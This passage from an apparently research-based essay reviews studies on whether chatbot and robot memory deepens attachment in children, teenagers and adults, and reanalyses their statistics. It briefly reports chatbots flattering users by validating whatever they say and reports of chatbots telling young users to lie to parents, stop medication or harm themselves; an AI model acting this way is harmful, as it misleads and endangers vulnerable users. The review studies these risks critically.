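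Real peers also react badly at times, which teaches teenagers what other people will accept. In *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts this with chatbots' tendency to validate whatever the user says. The group, which campaigns for less humanlike chatbots for minors, also cites a 2025 study by Kim, Xie and Yang that compared a chatbot style using the language of friendship and commitment with one stressing that the chatbot was not human. Adolescents with less family support preferred the friendly style, and those who preferred it had higher stress and anxiety.

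Kim, Xie and Yang's study provides direct evidence about teenagers and chatbots, and it suggests that a friendly, relationship-seeking style appeals most to those with the least support elsewhere. It doesn't show that this style made anyone anxious, since teenagers who are already anxious may want kinder replies. The study compared ways of speaking, which a company could change without altering the chatbot's memory.

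### Trying out an identity

The psychologist Erik Erikson described adolescence as the period when people work out an identity, partly by trying on roles and beliefs. James Marcia, who turned Erikson's ideas into a research method, used the term foreclosure for committing to an identity without exploring alternatives. A chatbot's long memory could encourage something similar. The girl might tell it at 14 that she is hopeless at maths and hates parties, and at 15 still get suggestions that assume both.

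This is Chivavibul's worry about a friend who never forgets, applied to the age when people have most reason to change their minds. It is plausible, but Erikson and Marcia were writing about families and societies. Parents and old friends also hold teenagers to what they used to be like, and a profile that the girl can open and correct may be easier to change than her mother's opinion of her. The risk is greatest when she cannot see the profile or does not notice that it shapes the replies.

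### Practice in disagreement and repair

Friends of the same age also teach each other how to quarrel. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children learn to take another person's point of view partly by arguing with equals, because neither child can overrule the other. Radesky and colleagues fear that an always-available, always-supportive chatbot lets teenagers avoid being vulnerable with other people, and so lose practice in the difficult experiences that build trust, resilience and social competence.

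Suppose the girl spends a week talking to a chatbot about Maya instead of ringing her. The chatbot has only the girl's side. If it stores what she says each evening, by Friday it can cite four days of Maya's unkindness and nothing that the girl did. A friend who knew them both might tell the girl that she started it. She would then have to decide whether to apologise, and would find out what happens if she does.

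A chatbot without memory would lose the one-sided record, but it could still take her side every night. Forgetting therefore does little about the lack of disagreement, which comes from sycophancy. Memory might even help her reconcile with Maya. If the two girls had quarrelled in October and made up after an apology, a chatbot that remembered this could remind her. For this to happen, a company would have to train the model to use a user's history to challenge them as well as to comfort them.

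The argument also assumes that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. If it replaces television or brooding alone, the girl loses no practice. Michael Robb of the non-profit Common Sense Media says in *AI Social Companions and Youth*, a March 2026 guide for parents from Children and Screens, that most children and teenagers who use AI companions do so for entertainment or out of curiosity. They may lose little practice. A lonely teenager who uses a chatbot in place of friends they find difficult would lose more, though that teenager might also have had fewer friends to practise with in the first place.

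### How much of the evidence concerns chatbots

The prediction that a chatbot's memory is riskier for children than for adults combines several claims, and researchers have tested most of them on something else.

| Claim | Source | Partner | Did the researchers vary what the partner knew about the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being known strengthens a child's bond | Georgetown University | Toy character | Yes, through personalisation |
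| Familiarity gives influence | Corriveau and Harris | Teacher | No |
| Attachment shapes influence | Corriveau and colleagues | Mother | No |
| Children credit machines with feelings | Kahn and colleagues | Robot | No |
| An agreeable partner displaces practice with peers | Radesky and colleagues | Chatbot | No; this is an argument, not an experiment |

The row most relevant to memory concerns toddlers, who are not the main users of chatbots, and the outcome that showed a benefit was learning to put objects in order. The claims about teenagers depend most on expert judgement. Radesky and colleagues acknowledge that research is limited, and they support their concern about dependence with a finding that lonelier adults report more emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They recommend limits on humanlike behaviour, data collection and features that prolong use, but do not single out cross-session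 memory.

Radesky and colleagues cite reports of chatbots advising young users to lie to their parents, stop taking medication or harm themselves. These reports show that misplaced trust in a chatbot can be dangerous whatever its source, so they support making replies safer at least as strongly as they support forgetting. Soft toys that contain AI models and remember conversations are already on sale. Researchers at the University of Washington invited eight children aged 6 to 11 to play with three of these toys, made by Curio. A session with eight children can show how they play with such toys, but not how the toys affect their development.

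None of these studies follows children's development over years of AI use. Research on robots doesn't fill this gap, because most of the experiments reviewed in *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues, 2024) lasted only one or a few sessions. The longest ran for 45 sessions, with 12 toddlers. Corriveau and colleagues tested children with the hybrid animals 46 months after the Strange Situation. A study of that length starting in April 2024, when ChatGPT first gained memory, would finish in February 2028. A shorter experiment can at least isolate the effect of memory by giving some children a partner that remembers them and others the same partner without memory. Researchers have begun to do this with robots.

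## Experiments with robots that remember children

Robotics researchers became interested in memory largely because children tire of robots after a few sessions. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, cite a two-month field trial in which children who felt they could be friends with a robot kept talking to it, while those who saw it as a machine lost interest. The three researchers hoped that children would be more likely to befriend a robot with memory and return to it. They and others compared such a robot with one that forgot, so their control groups also test whether designed forgetting keeps children more distant from a robot.

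### How the robots used memory

*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017) compared three versions of PIPER, a robot torso whose movements a hidden person controlled. Sixty-seven children aged 4 to 10 each had four conversations with one version during an hour-long visit. Between conversations, the children played games out of the robot's sight, and PIPER then talked to them about the games.

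The version without memory had to ask each child what they had just been doing. The second version referred to earlier conversations and greeted the child with "you're back!" The third also volunteered feelings and opinions that matched the child's, and in the last conversation it used ratings the child had filled in elsewhere to guess the child's favourite game. The third version therefore tested wider data collection as well as memory.

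Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks ran a longer experiment at a Dutch school. Forty-six children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, talked to a small humanoid robot called Hero for about 15 minutes in each of five sessions over two months. Two children in the group whose robot had no memory left after three sessions to concentrate on their schoolwork, so the analysis covers 20 children from that group and 24 whose robot remembered them. Hero ran without a human operator, but professional writers had scripted its lines, leaving blanks for software to fill with the child's earlier answers.

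From the second session on, Hero used its memory about once a minute. It said the child's name, mentioned their favourite animal, chose topics they liked and promised to return to one of them next time. It also carried the child's decisions from one episode of a story to the next, and began and ended each session with a secret handshake the child had helped invent. In the control group, Hero waved instead of using a handshake and spoke generic lines of the same length, such as "I learned about dogs" in place of "I know you like sheep".

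To protect the children's privacy, Hero asked only about harmless subjects such as food, colours and animals. As with the Georgetown toy, a filter on emotional disclosures would not have changed what Hero remembered.

### Closeness over weeks and months

The children rated their closeness to Hero on a five-point scale after the first, third and fifth sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly until the fifth session, when the children Hero remembered averaged 3.95 and the others 3.41. That gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Ligthart and colleagues report it as a partial eta squared of 0.40, meaning memory accounted for 40% of the variation in the final scores.

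The children's closeness to Hero fell in both groups between the third and fifth sessions, but it fell less when the robot remembered them. The researchers suggest that children first rate the friendship they hope to have with a robot and later the one they actually have. Memory may therefore have prevented some disappointment. Similarly, the students in Ray and colleagues' study reacted more to being forgotten than to being remembered.

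Interest followed a similar pattern. After the last session, the median willingness to talk to Hero again was 4.8 out of 5 with memory and 4.3 without, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. The test of whether the groups changed differently across the five sessions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Forgetting reduced the robot's appeal, but the children whom Hero forgot were still keen to come back.

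The videos showed a clearer difference. One coder scored the children's gaze, expressions and gestures from −2 to +2, and they reacted more positively to the moments that used memory than to the generic equivalents, by at least 1.6 standard deviations. When Hero mentioned something a child had told it, 36% smiled, compared with 6% who smiled at a generic line. The secret handshake drew smiles from 44%, compared with 14% for the wave, but the handshake was a dance move set to a TikTok song, which is more fun than a wave even without the memory.

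The robot's memory did not lead the children to say more about themselves, although social penetration theory predicts that it would. The researchers measured disclosure by counting the words in answers to questions such as why chilli pepper was the child's favourite pizza topping, which is weak evidence of whether a child would tell Hero a secret.

A second project gave a robot mathematics tutor the same kind of memory. Ligthart, de Droog and colleagues (2023), in *Design specifications for a social robot math tutor*, had 130 children aged 8 to 11 practise multiplication with a robot in three sessions within a week. After the third session, children whose robot had memory did not differ from the others on a six-question friendship scale. On the question of whether the robot felt like a friend, they scored 3.64 out of 4 and the others 3.47. The researchers call this difference significant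 on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.08.

*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth session with 113 of the same children after a nine-month break. With each child in the memory group, the robot used the child's name, performed their handshake and recalled five of the child's interests or preferences. The other children got a wave, a "nice to see you again" and a fresh introduction.

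Being remembered may have limited the decline in children's relationship with the robot over the break. Without memory, the median relationship score fell from 3.8 out of 4 to 3.6. Scores also slipped in the group with memory, but its median stayed at 3.8. The gap between the groups after the break was 0.37 standard deviations and just significant (p = 0.048). But the groups' declines did not differ significantly (p = 0.19), so the evidence that memory protected the relationship is weak.

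This larger study found a much smaller effect than the experiment with Hero. Small experiments that find an effect often overestimate it. The maths sessions also left less room for personal conversation, and they numbered four rather than five.

### Feeling remembered by a robot that forgot

A memory reference can affect a child only if the child recognises it. For example, the tutor might mention a robot friend with an orange head because the child once named orange as a favourite colour. If the child has forgotten saying so, the orange head is just a detail in a story.

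After the break, children who noticed more references to what they had said also reported a somewhat stronger relationship with the robot (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation between feeling remembered and the strength of the relationship was 0.19. Neither noticing references nor feeling remembered was related to wanting to see the robot more often. Ligthart and colleagues conclude that references work only if children notice them. This is plausible, but children who already like a robot may also credit it with a better memory.

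Some children felt remembered by the robot that had no access to its memory, in some cases just because it said "nice to see you again". After the first three sessions, children who met this robot were fairly sure it was using what they had told it, although all its lines were generic. In interviews after the fourth session, 38% of them felt remembered but couldn't say why, and another 19% wrongly believed it had recalled their interests, name or handshake.

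This complicates designed forgetting, because removing a system's memory doesn't necessarily remove the user's sense of being known. A company could switch off recall for minors and keep part of the effect with a stock greeting. A rule meant to weaken users' sense of continuity would have to cover what a product implies about its memory as well as what it stores. The false impressions faded somewhat with experience, since the group without memory perceived fewer references after the fourth session than after the third.

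The interviews also roughly indicate how much being forgotten by a robot hurts a child. Of the 55 children whose interviews the researchers analysed, about seven did not feel remembered. Most were ambivalent, and two were disappointed. One child saw an advantage in being able to give the robot more up-to-date information. These children had met the robot, a maths tutor, three times, nine months earlier, and a child who confides in a chatbot every night might take being forgotten much harder.

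### Memory and learning

In the maths project, personal memory made no significant difference over the first three sessions to how many sums children got right or how quickly they answered. Guidance after a mistake did help. The robot broke the sum into easier steps and let the child try again. By the third session, the median child with guidance got every sum right and took 21 seconds per answer, compared with 70% right and 31 seconds for the median child without it. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that the second chance helped more than the explanation did. The robot needed only the current conversation to give this guidance.

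*Back to School* reports no maths scores, so it does not show whether being remembered after the break helped the children learn. It does show that personal information goes stale. In the fourth session, the software based about 60% of the personalised maths stories on what children had said nine months before. The children found these stories no more interesting than generic ones, although they had found personalised stories more interesting in the first phase. Deleting this information after a few months might therefore have done little harm to the lessons, though it would also have removed the handshake and the five recalled preferences.

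In both groups the tutor adjusted the difficulty of the sums to the child's answers. The project therefore tested the effect of forgetting personal details, such as a pupil's favourite animal, but not the effect of forgetting what the pupil struggles with, such as the seven times table.

*I Remember You! Interaction with Memory for an Empathic Virtual Robotic Tutor* (Hastie, Lim and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of a tutor remembering the task itself. Thirty-six pupils aged 11 and 12 worked in pairs, first on a short map exercise with a robot called Susie and then on an outdoor treasure hunt with an animated Susie on a tablet. For half of them, Susie referred back to the map exercise, such as by reminding them that they had used the compass and could use it again. These pupils made fewer detours, scoring 9.89 out of 11 for their route, compared with 9.22 for the others.

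The researchers called this difference statistically significant, but they counted each of the 36 pupils separately, although both members of a pair walked the same route. If they had counted the 18 pairs instead, the difference would probably not be significant. If the difference is real, it suggests that a tutor should remember which skills a pupil has practised. A selective filter could allow that while blocking personal disclosures.

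Some researchers are more optimistic about personal memory. MIT Media Lab's *Kids relationships and learning with social robots* lists references to shared experiences among the "relational" behaviours that build a bond, and reports that robots using some of these behaviours often increased children's learning and engagement. The list also includes responsiveness, helping and telling personal stories, which a robot can do without remembering anyone.

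### When memory puts children off

Memory seems to have made Susie less likeable, the opposite of what Hastie and colleagues had expected. After the treasure hunt, pupils whose Susie remembered the map exercise rated how much they liked it at 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.33 in the other group, and found its instructions harder to follow. They also rated it less soft-hearted than they had before the hunt. The researchers suggest that Susie came across as a hard taskmaster because it reminded pupils of lessons when they wanted to enjoy being out of school. The memory group had liked Susie slightly less from the start, at 4.11 against 4.33, so part of the gap existed before the reminders.

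Age may also affect whether children welcome a robot's memory. Leite and colleagues concluded that PIPER's memory appealed to older children, while younger ones preferred the simple questions asked by the robot without memory. They based this partly on the children's ratings, after the first and last conversations, of how much they liked PIPER on a five-point scale.

| Age and version of PIPER | After the first conversation | After the last |
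|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6, no memory | 4.14 | 4.64 |
| 4 to 6, memory | 4.39 | 4.31 |
| 4 to 6, memory and opinions | 4.82 | 4.64 |
| 7 to 10, no memory | 4.54 | 4.62 |
| 7 to 10, memory | 4.25 | 4.58 |
| 7 to 10, memory and opinions | 3.91 | 4.46 |

The gains fit that conclusion, but in the final scores, older children liked the version without memory at least as much as the other two. The first conversation was the same for everyone apart from the goodbye, so the differences in the first column must be almost entirely due to chance. In each age group, the children who gained most had started lowest. Each figure comes from only about 11 children, so their scores may simply have moved back towards the average.

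Other measures offer a little more support for memory. At the end of the visit, the children gave a sticker to the robot they thought was the smartest of the three they had met. PIPER got 9 stickers from the group whose robot had no memory, 13 from the second group and 16 from the third. Leite and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their chi-square value gives p ≈ 0.07 in an ordinary test. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of favourite robot.

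In the last conversation, children showed pleasure at 36% of the key moments with the version that volunteered opinions, 16% with the version that only referred back, and 21% with the version that had no memory. Only the difference between the two versions with memory was significant. The researchers attribute it to the robot's guess about the child's favourite game, which seemed to please children of all ages. If they are right, children respond more to conclusions about them than to repeated facts, and a forgetting rule that covers saved facts but not inferences would leave the more powerful kind of memory in place.

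A robot can also reveal that it knows something the child never told it. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, by Leite and Lehman, describes a pilot with 28 children aged 4 to 10. Each child secretly chose two superhero figures and shut them in a treasure chest, but hidden radio tags let the software identify them. The child then carried the closed chest to a robot named Jimmy and talked about a story they had made up earlier. Jimmy replied to half the children with a story about the two figures in the chest, and to the rest with a story about characters they had already mentioned.

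Most of the children whose secret the robot Jimmy revealed looked at the chest to check that it was still closed. They also looked away from the robot and the adults more often than the control group did. On a scale where 5 was very positive, accompanying adults, mostly parents, rated the reactions of 7- to 10-year-olds at 3.29 when Jimmy revealed the secret and 4.60 when it did not. Their ratings of 4- to 6-year-olds hardly differed between the two groups, though younger children may have hidden their feelings. The researchers suspect that some children were embarrassed, perhaps because they thought they had opened the chest by accident.

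Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked Jimmy or wanted to play again. With 14 children in each group, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference, and Jimmy revealed nothing that mattered to the children. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on children's unease to protect them. A child could be startled that a chatbot knows what they searched for last night and still talk to it the next day.

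### From scripted robots to chatbots

These researchers counted closeness with the robot as a success. None of them measured emotional dependence, manipulation, or whether children spent less time with friends. A high score on a friendship scale also doesn't show that a child is attached to the robot.

The children also had little contact with the robots. A child who completed all five sessions with Hero spent about 75 minutes talking to it, which a teenager could exceed with a chatbot in one evening. A researcher stayed in the room throughout the experiments with Hero and the maths tutor. The oldest children in any of these studies were 12, so the results don't cover teenagers, who are the main focus of the debate over companion apps.

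Scripts help isolate the effect of memory, because the two groups hear nearly the same conversation otherwise. With a language model, memory could have a smaller or larger effect on closeness. The effect might be smaller because a model can respond to whatever a child has just said even without memory, whereas Hero's generic lines could sound as if nobody was listening. But it could also be larger, since a model with memory can bring up a quarrel or a fear as well as a favourite animal.

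Researchers have started to compare robots that run on language models with and without long-term memory. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 participants rated robots in both conditions. Memory strongly improved how well the robots seemed to recall earlier information and know the person's preferences, but had a smaller effect on how natural the conversation felt. None of these three ratings measures closeness.

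A trial to measure attachment could recruit families who already own a talking toy with memory and switch the memory off for half of the families. After a few months, the researchers would take all the toys away for a week and record how often each child asked for their toy and how upset they were without it. The trial would not make any child more attached than they would otherwise have been, though some children might be hurt when a familiar toy no longer remembered them.

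## Trials that switched memory on and off for adults

Researchers have tested memory on far more adults than children. Nearly 3,000 people took part in two randomised trials that compared chatbots with and without cross-session memory. The chatbots were language models that could respond to anything participants said, whereas most of the children's robots followed scripts. Because the trials were randomised, they can separate the effects of memory from the habits of people who choose a chatbot that remembers. They are the most direct evidence on whether forgetting would weaken attachment, and in both, memory had less effect than the theory predicts.

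### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) paid 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the British population in age, gender and race. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released for anyone to download and modify.

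The researchers varied the chatbot's memory, the topic of conversation and how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Half the participants discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated British politics. In the memory group, a second model summarised each day's conversation, and software added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions from the second day on. The summaries covered the user's circumstances, preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and anything it had said about its own identity, which helped it stay consistent about itself as well as the user. In the other group, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations.

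To control warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. This vector made the chatbot express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in a continuing bond. The researchers set the level of warmth by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Larger numbers strengthened the effect, and negative numbers made the chatbot cold and formal. In tests, user requests to act more like a close friend or more like a tool barely changed the style set by the vector, but they easily overrode a style set by written instructions.

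Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. It also had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, measured with questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The helpfulness result is surprising because companies promote memory as a way to make chatbots more useful. A ten-minute chat about a topic from a menu may offer few chances to use remembered information.

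Memory did change how people thought about the chatbot. On a 100-point scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", participants whose chatbot had memory rated it 2.98 points closer to "friend". The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 0.47 to 5.50. These participants also rated AI assistants in general 4.53 points higher on seeming conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on the two ratings, 14.48 and 11.01 points respectively.

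That comparison exaggerates the advantage of changing a real product's warmth instead of its memory. The figures for warmth compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, and few companies would sell a chatbot as cold as −1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at 0.28. Moving such a model to −0.5 would cover about half the distance between the average warm setting and the average cold one. If the friend rating changed linearly with warmth, which was only roughly true, it would fall by about 7.5 points, still more than twice the effect of memory.

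### Effects on attachment

Each week, participants also rated four signs of attachment. Separation distress was sadness that the week's conversations were over. Perceived understanding combined feeling connected, feeling understood and believing that the AI was aware of one's thoughts. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it had said. Self-disclosure was comfort with sharing personal thoughts. Compared with cold models, warm models raised separation distress by 6.04 points, perceived understanding by 10.34, reliance by 2.71 and self-disclosure by 2.47.

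Kirk and colleagues plot memory's effect on each of these measures but discuss it only in general terms, writing that memory improved "some markers of relational health" and mostly had no effect. Whether a rise in these markers is an improvement depends on one's view of the relationship. Someone who wants companions to comfort lonely people would welcome a chatbot that makes users feel better understood, but an advocate of forgetting would see that feeling as a step towards attachment.

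Even a trial of this size could have missed an effect of memory on some of these measures. The comparison between topics indicates the trial's precision, because it also split the participants nearly in half. For understanding, reliance and disclosure, the 95% intervals for topic extended 2.0 to 2.3 points either side of the estimate, and those for memory should be about as wide. An estimate for memory would then have to exceed about 2 points to be significant, and one just below that would still be compatible with a true effect of about 4 points.

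An effect of 4 points on perceived understanding would be less than half that of warmth. But warmth added less than 3 points to reliance and disclosure, so a non-significant result for memory on those measures would not show that memory matters less than warmth.

The averages may also hide an interaction between memory and the chatbot's warmth. Two-fifths of the memory group talked to a deliberately cold chatbot, and a cold chatbot that knows about someone's divorce could seem to be keeping a file on them rather than acting as a friend. If memory brings people closer to a warm chatbot and puts them off a cold one, the two effects would partly cancel out.

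### The illusion of personalisation

Participants could tell whether the chatbot had memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100. Those whose chatbot had no memory still gave an average of 33.0, well above zero. Within this second group, participants with a warm model rated its personalisation 13.2 points higher than those with a cold one did.

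Kirk and colleagues call this an illusion of personalisation, and suggest it may explain why real memory added so little. A warm reply such as "that sounds just like you" implies that the chatbot knows the person when it doesn't. If people already feel that a friendly chatbot knows them, giving it their history may change little. Some of the children who met a forgetful robot also thought it knew them after it said it was nice to see them again.

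The illusion is probably too small to be the whole explanation. It added 13.2 points, about a quarter of the 50.6-point gap between people whose chatbot had memory and people whose chatbot did not. Real memory therefore strongly affected whether the chatbot seemed to remember, but it changed the friend rating by only about 3 points.

People may not feel known just because they notice that a chatbot remembers facts about them. A bank's computer records every purchase a customer has made, but few customers feel understood by it. Perceived understanding also fell by 1.70 points a week across all the groups during the four weeks of conversation.

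### Five days of relationship advice

Memory was the main subject of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, whereas Kirk and colleagues studied it as a side question. Akbulut and colleagues also chose conversations in which memory ought to matter. Participants discussed their boundaries with someone in their life on one day, a time when someone had hurt them on another, and how to have a difficult conversation on a third. A chatbot that remembered which friend drained a user's energy could later help the user decide what to say to that friend.

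Besides the groups with and without memory, this trial had a survey group. Before the conversations began, every participant answered a questionnaire about their personality, recent life events, work, hobbies, values and goals. For the survey group, a model turned the answers into a plain-English summary, which the chatbot had from the first day. The chatbot therefore had a lot of information about these users but no memory of what they had told it in conversation. This design partly separates knowledge of a person from a shared history, which ordinary memory combines.

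After each session, participants rated how close they felt to the AI by choosing one of seven pictures in which two circles, representing themselves and the AI, overlapped to different degrees. Closeness averaged 4.16 out of 7 without memory, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, and none of the differences was significant.

The published figures also show how large an effect the trial could have missed. The estimated difference between memory and no memory was 0.025 points, with a *z* value of 0.193. Since *z* is the estimate divided by its standard error, the standard error is 0.025 ÷ 0.193, or about 0.13. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

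0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.13 = −0.23 to +0.28

Memory is therefore unlikely to have raised average closeness by more than about 0.28 points on the seven-point scale. Across all groups, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.60 points from the first day to the fifth. Any average effect of memory was probably less than half that increase.

But that five-day average includes the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember. A better test of whether memory builds closeness is whether closeness grew faster with it. Closeness grew an estimated 0.03 points per session faster with memory, with a standard error of 0.03 and an interval from about −0.03 to +0.09. Over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, memory could have changed the growth by between −0.12 and +0.36 points. For example, closeness might have grown by 0.96 points with memory and 0.60 without it, and the trial could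 have failed to detect the difference.

The result is therefore evidence against a large effect within a week, but not against a small one that accumulates. If the extra 0.03 points per session were real and continued for 30 sessions, memory would add 0.9 points. But the growth might just as well stop after two weeks, because a seven-point scale leaves limited room for it.

The design may also have weakened the effect of being remembered. The researchers told the chatbot to use personal information subtly and not to say directly that it had a summary of past conversations. For example, it was supposed to suggest a quiet library to someone who liked quiet places without mentioning the preference. Many commercial chatbots openly refer to what a user told them last week. If people feel valued when someone visibly remembers them, as Pintea and Ray found, then subtle use of memory removes some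 of the evidence that they were remembered. Participants still noticed a difference, rating the chatbot with memory 0.80 points higher than the control on a seven-point measure of personalisation.

The chatbots' instructions differed in more than memory. After the first session, people in the memory group were already less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, although their chatbot had no past conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the different instructions may explain this. The published instructions for the personalised chatbots also include a request to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, which the control's instructions lack. This request could have made the personalised chatbots less intense and offset some of the closeness that memory created.

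### Disclosure, suggestions and advice from people

Some of the trial's other results point to an effect of memory, but most are exploratory. Making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so Akbulut and colleagues registered certain outcomes in advance and corrected them for the number of tests. They did not apply this correction to the rest. Their analysis contains 71 statistical terms across 16 outcomes, and three or four would be expected to have a *p* value below 0.05 even if none reflected a real effect.

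| Outcome | Memory compared with no memory | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.025 points higher; not significant | Planned, corrected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | 0.12 more; not significant | Planned, corrected |
| Self-rated depth of conversation | No significant difference | Planned, corrected |
| Comfort asking people for advice | No significant difference | Planned, corrected |
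| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 points higher; not significant | Planned, corrected |
| Disclosures counted in transcripts | Grew faster, by 0.096 per session (p = 0.011) | Exploratory, uncorrected |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | 0.48 more (p = 0.027) | Exploratory, uncorrected |
| Willingness to act on advice after the first session | 0.34 points lower (p = 0.003) | Exploratory, uncorrected |
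| Belief that seeking emotional care from AI is acceptable | 0.18 points lower (p = 0.036) | Exploratory, uncorrected |

The disclosure result matters most for designed forgetting. A model counted each feeling, opinion, experience or fact that participants revealed about themselves. The count grew in every group but fastest with memory, and the additional disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. Overall, the count averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052 after correction for comparing three groups). Participants who had memory switched on did not, however, describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate.

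People may therefore tell a chatbot with memory more without noticing. The additional disclosures may instead have been trivial, since the method counted a preference for red wine as much as a confession. Social penetration theory predicts that disclosure and closeness grow together, but here memory may have increased disclosure without a detectable increase in closeness. If the result holds up, it supports limiting memory more for reasons of privacy and manipulation than of attachment, because a company would learn more about its users even if they felt no closer to its product.

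In the overreliance test, participants received 20 suggested uses for a paperclip. Ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were impossible, such as slicing bread. Participants whose AI had memory accepted about half a suggestion more from the sensible list on average, but not significantly more from the impossible one. Accepting good suggestions was reasonable because participants believed that valid ideas would earn them a bonus. The result looks more like a slight increase in willingness to take help than a loss of judgement, and neither would amount to manipulation.

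The trial also tested whether talking to a chatbot changed how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. By the end, participants were more comfortable consulting the chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert such as a therapist. Comfort with all three human sources fell over the five days in the groups with and without memory. It did not fall in the survey group, whose members ended up significantly more comfortable asking an expert than the control group was.

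Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems more like a person, and can more easily take a person's place, when it remembers past conversations than when it works from a questionnaire. This doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. On this evidence, switching memory off would not have protected people's willingness to turn to others.

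At the end of the week, the memory group also found it less acceptable than the control group did to seek advice or emotional care from AI. This runs against the fear that memory makes AI companionship seem normal. The finding is as exploratory as the disclosure result, so the two deserve equal weight.

### A robot that remembered its viewers

A smaller experiment found a clearer benefit for how people saw the robot. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) studied Kim, a humanoid robot head at Stuttgart Media University. Forty-three people, mostly students, gave their names and five preferences, including a comfort food, a hobby and a dream destination. A week later, each watched two videos of Kim answering the same six remarks. In one, Kim made generic suggestions, such as ordering pizza. In the other, it used the viewer's preferences, for example suggesting ramen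 and adding that the viewer had called it their favourite comfort meal.

On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the robot's warmth at 3.91 with memory and 3.07 without it. They rated its trustworthiness at 4.09 and 3.21. They found the robot about equally disturbing with and without memory, with average scores of 4.23 and 4.22. However, only 27 of the 43 viewers preferred the version with memory, which is not significantly more than half.

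Akbulut and colleagues found that memory had no effect on how friendly, kind or pleasant their chatbot seemed. Kim's result may differ because viewers saw both versions, one after the other, and could easily notice the difference, while each person in the two large trials met only one version. Kim's chatbot also said openly that it remembered, while Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to be discreet. Ramen may also simply have been a better suggestion than pizza for someone who loves ramen.

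The viewers never spoke to Kim, and the researchers had entered the preferences into its memory by hand. The study therefore measured first impressions of a robot with stored preferences, not how a relationship develops. Aschenbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if the robot unexpectedly recalled a sensitive detail in a live conversation.

The contrast between versions may also matter outside the laboratory. Someone whose companion app loses its memory after an update can compare the new version with the old one, as Kim's viewers could. None of these experiments removed a system's memory after people had become used to it, so they are better evidence about starting new users without memory than about removing it for existing users.

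### The effect of coming back every day

Memory had little effect in these trials, but people still grew closer to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues point to repeated exposure as the reason. Over five days, participants in every group came to rate the chatbot as closer, more competent and more useful, and their conversations as more intimate.

Repeated exposure could plausibly have caused the growth, but the trial did not test this, because everyone in the analysis had five sessions. The topic also changed every day, and a conversation about an old hurt may feel more intimate than one about the qualities of a good friendship. The analysis excludes the people who dropped out, about 10% of those who began, and they may have been those who liked the chatbot least. These problems affect the explanation for the growth more than the finding about memory, since the dropout rate did not differ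 significantly between the groups.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to a test by running a separate study in which 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot. At the end, participants in both studies learned that the servers would shut down. They could either say goodbye to the AI, which took time and earned no extra money, or finish immediately. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but did not assign people at random, so other differences could explain some of the gap.

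Participants' separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Over time, they found warm models less engaging and cold ones more engaging. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting separating from liking, a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. In 23% of participants, sadness about the conversations ending grew while liking for the AI fell. This figure counts any rise or fall, however small, so many of these people may have changed very little. Warm models and emotional topics both made the pattern more common, but the researchers did not test whether memory did.

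Studies that did not vary memory also suggest that regular use can create some attachment, at least when people try to form a bond. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 adults to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. Agreement with the statement "I feel attached" to the AI increased by about 33 percentage points in the first group. But the suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some participants may have reported attachment because they thought the researchers expected it.

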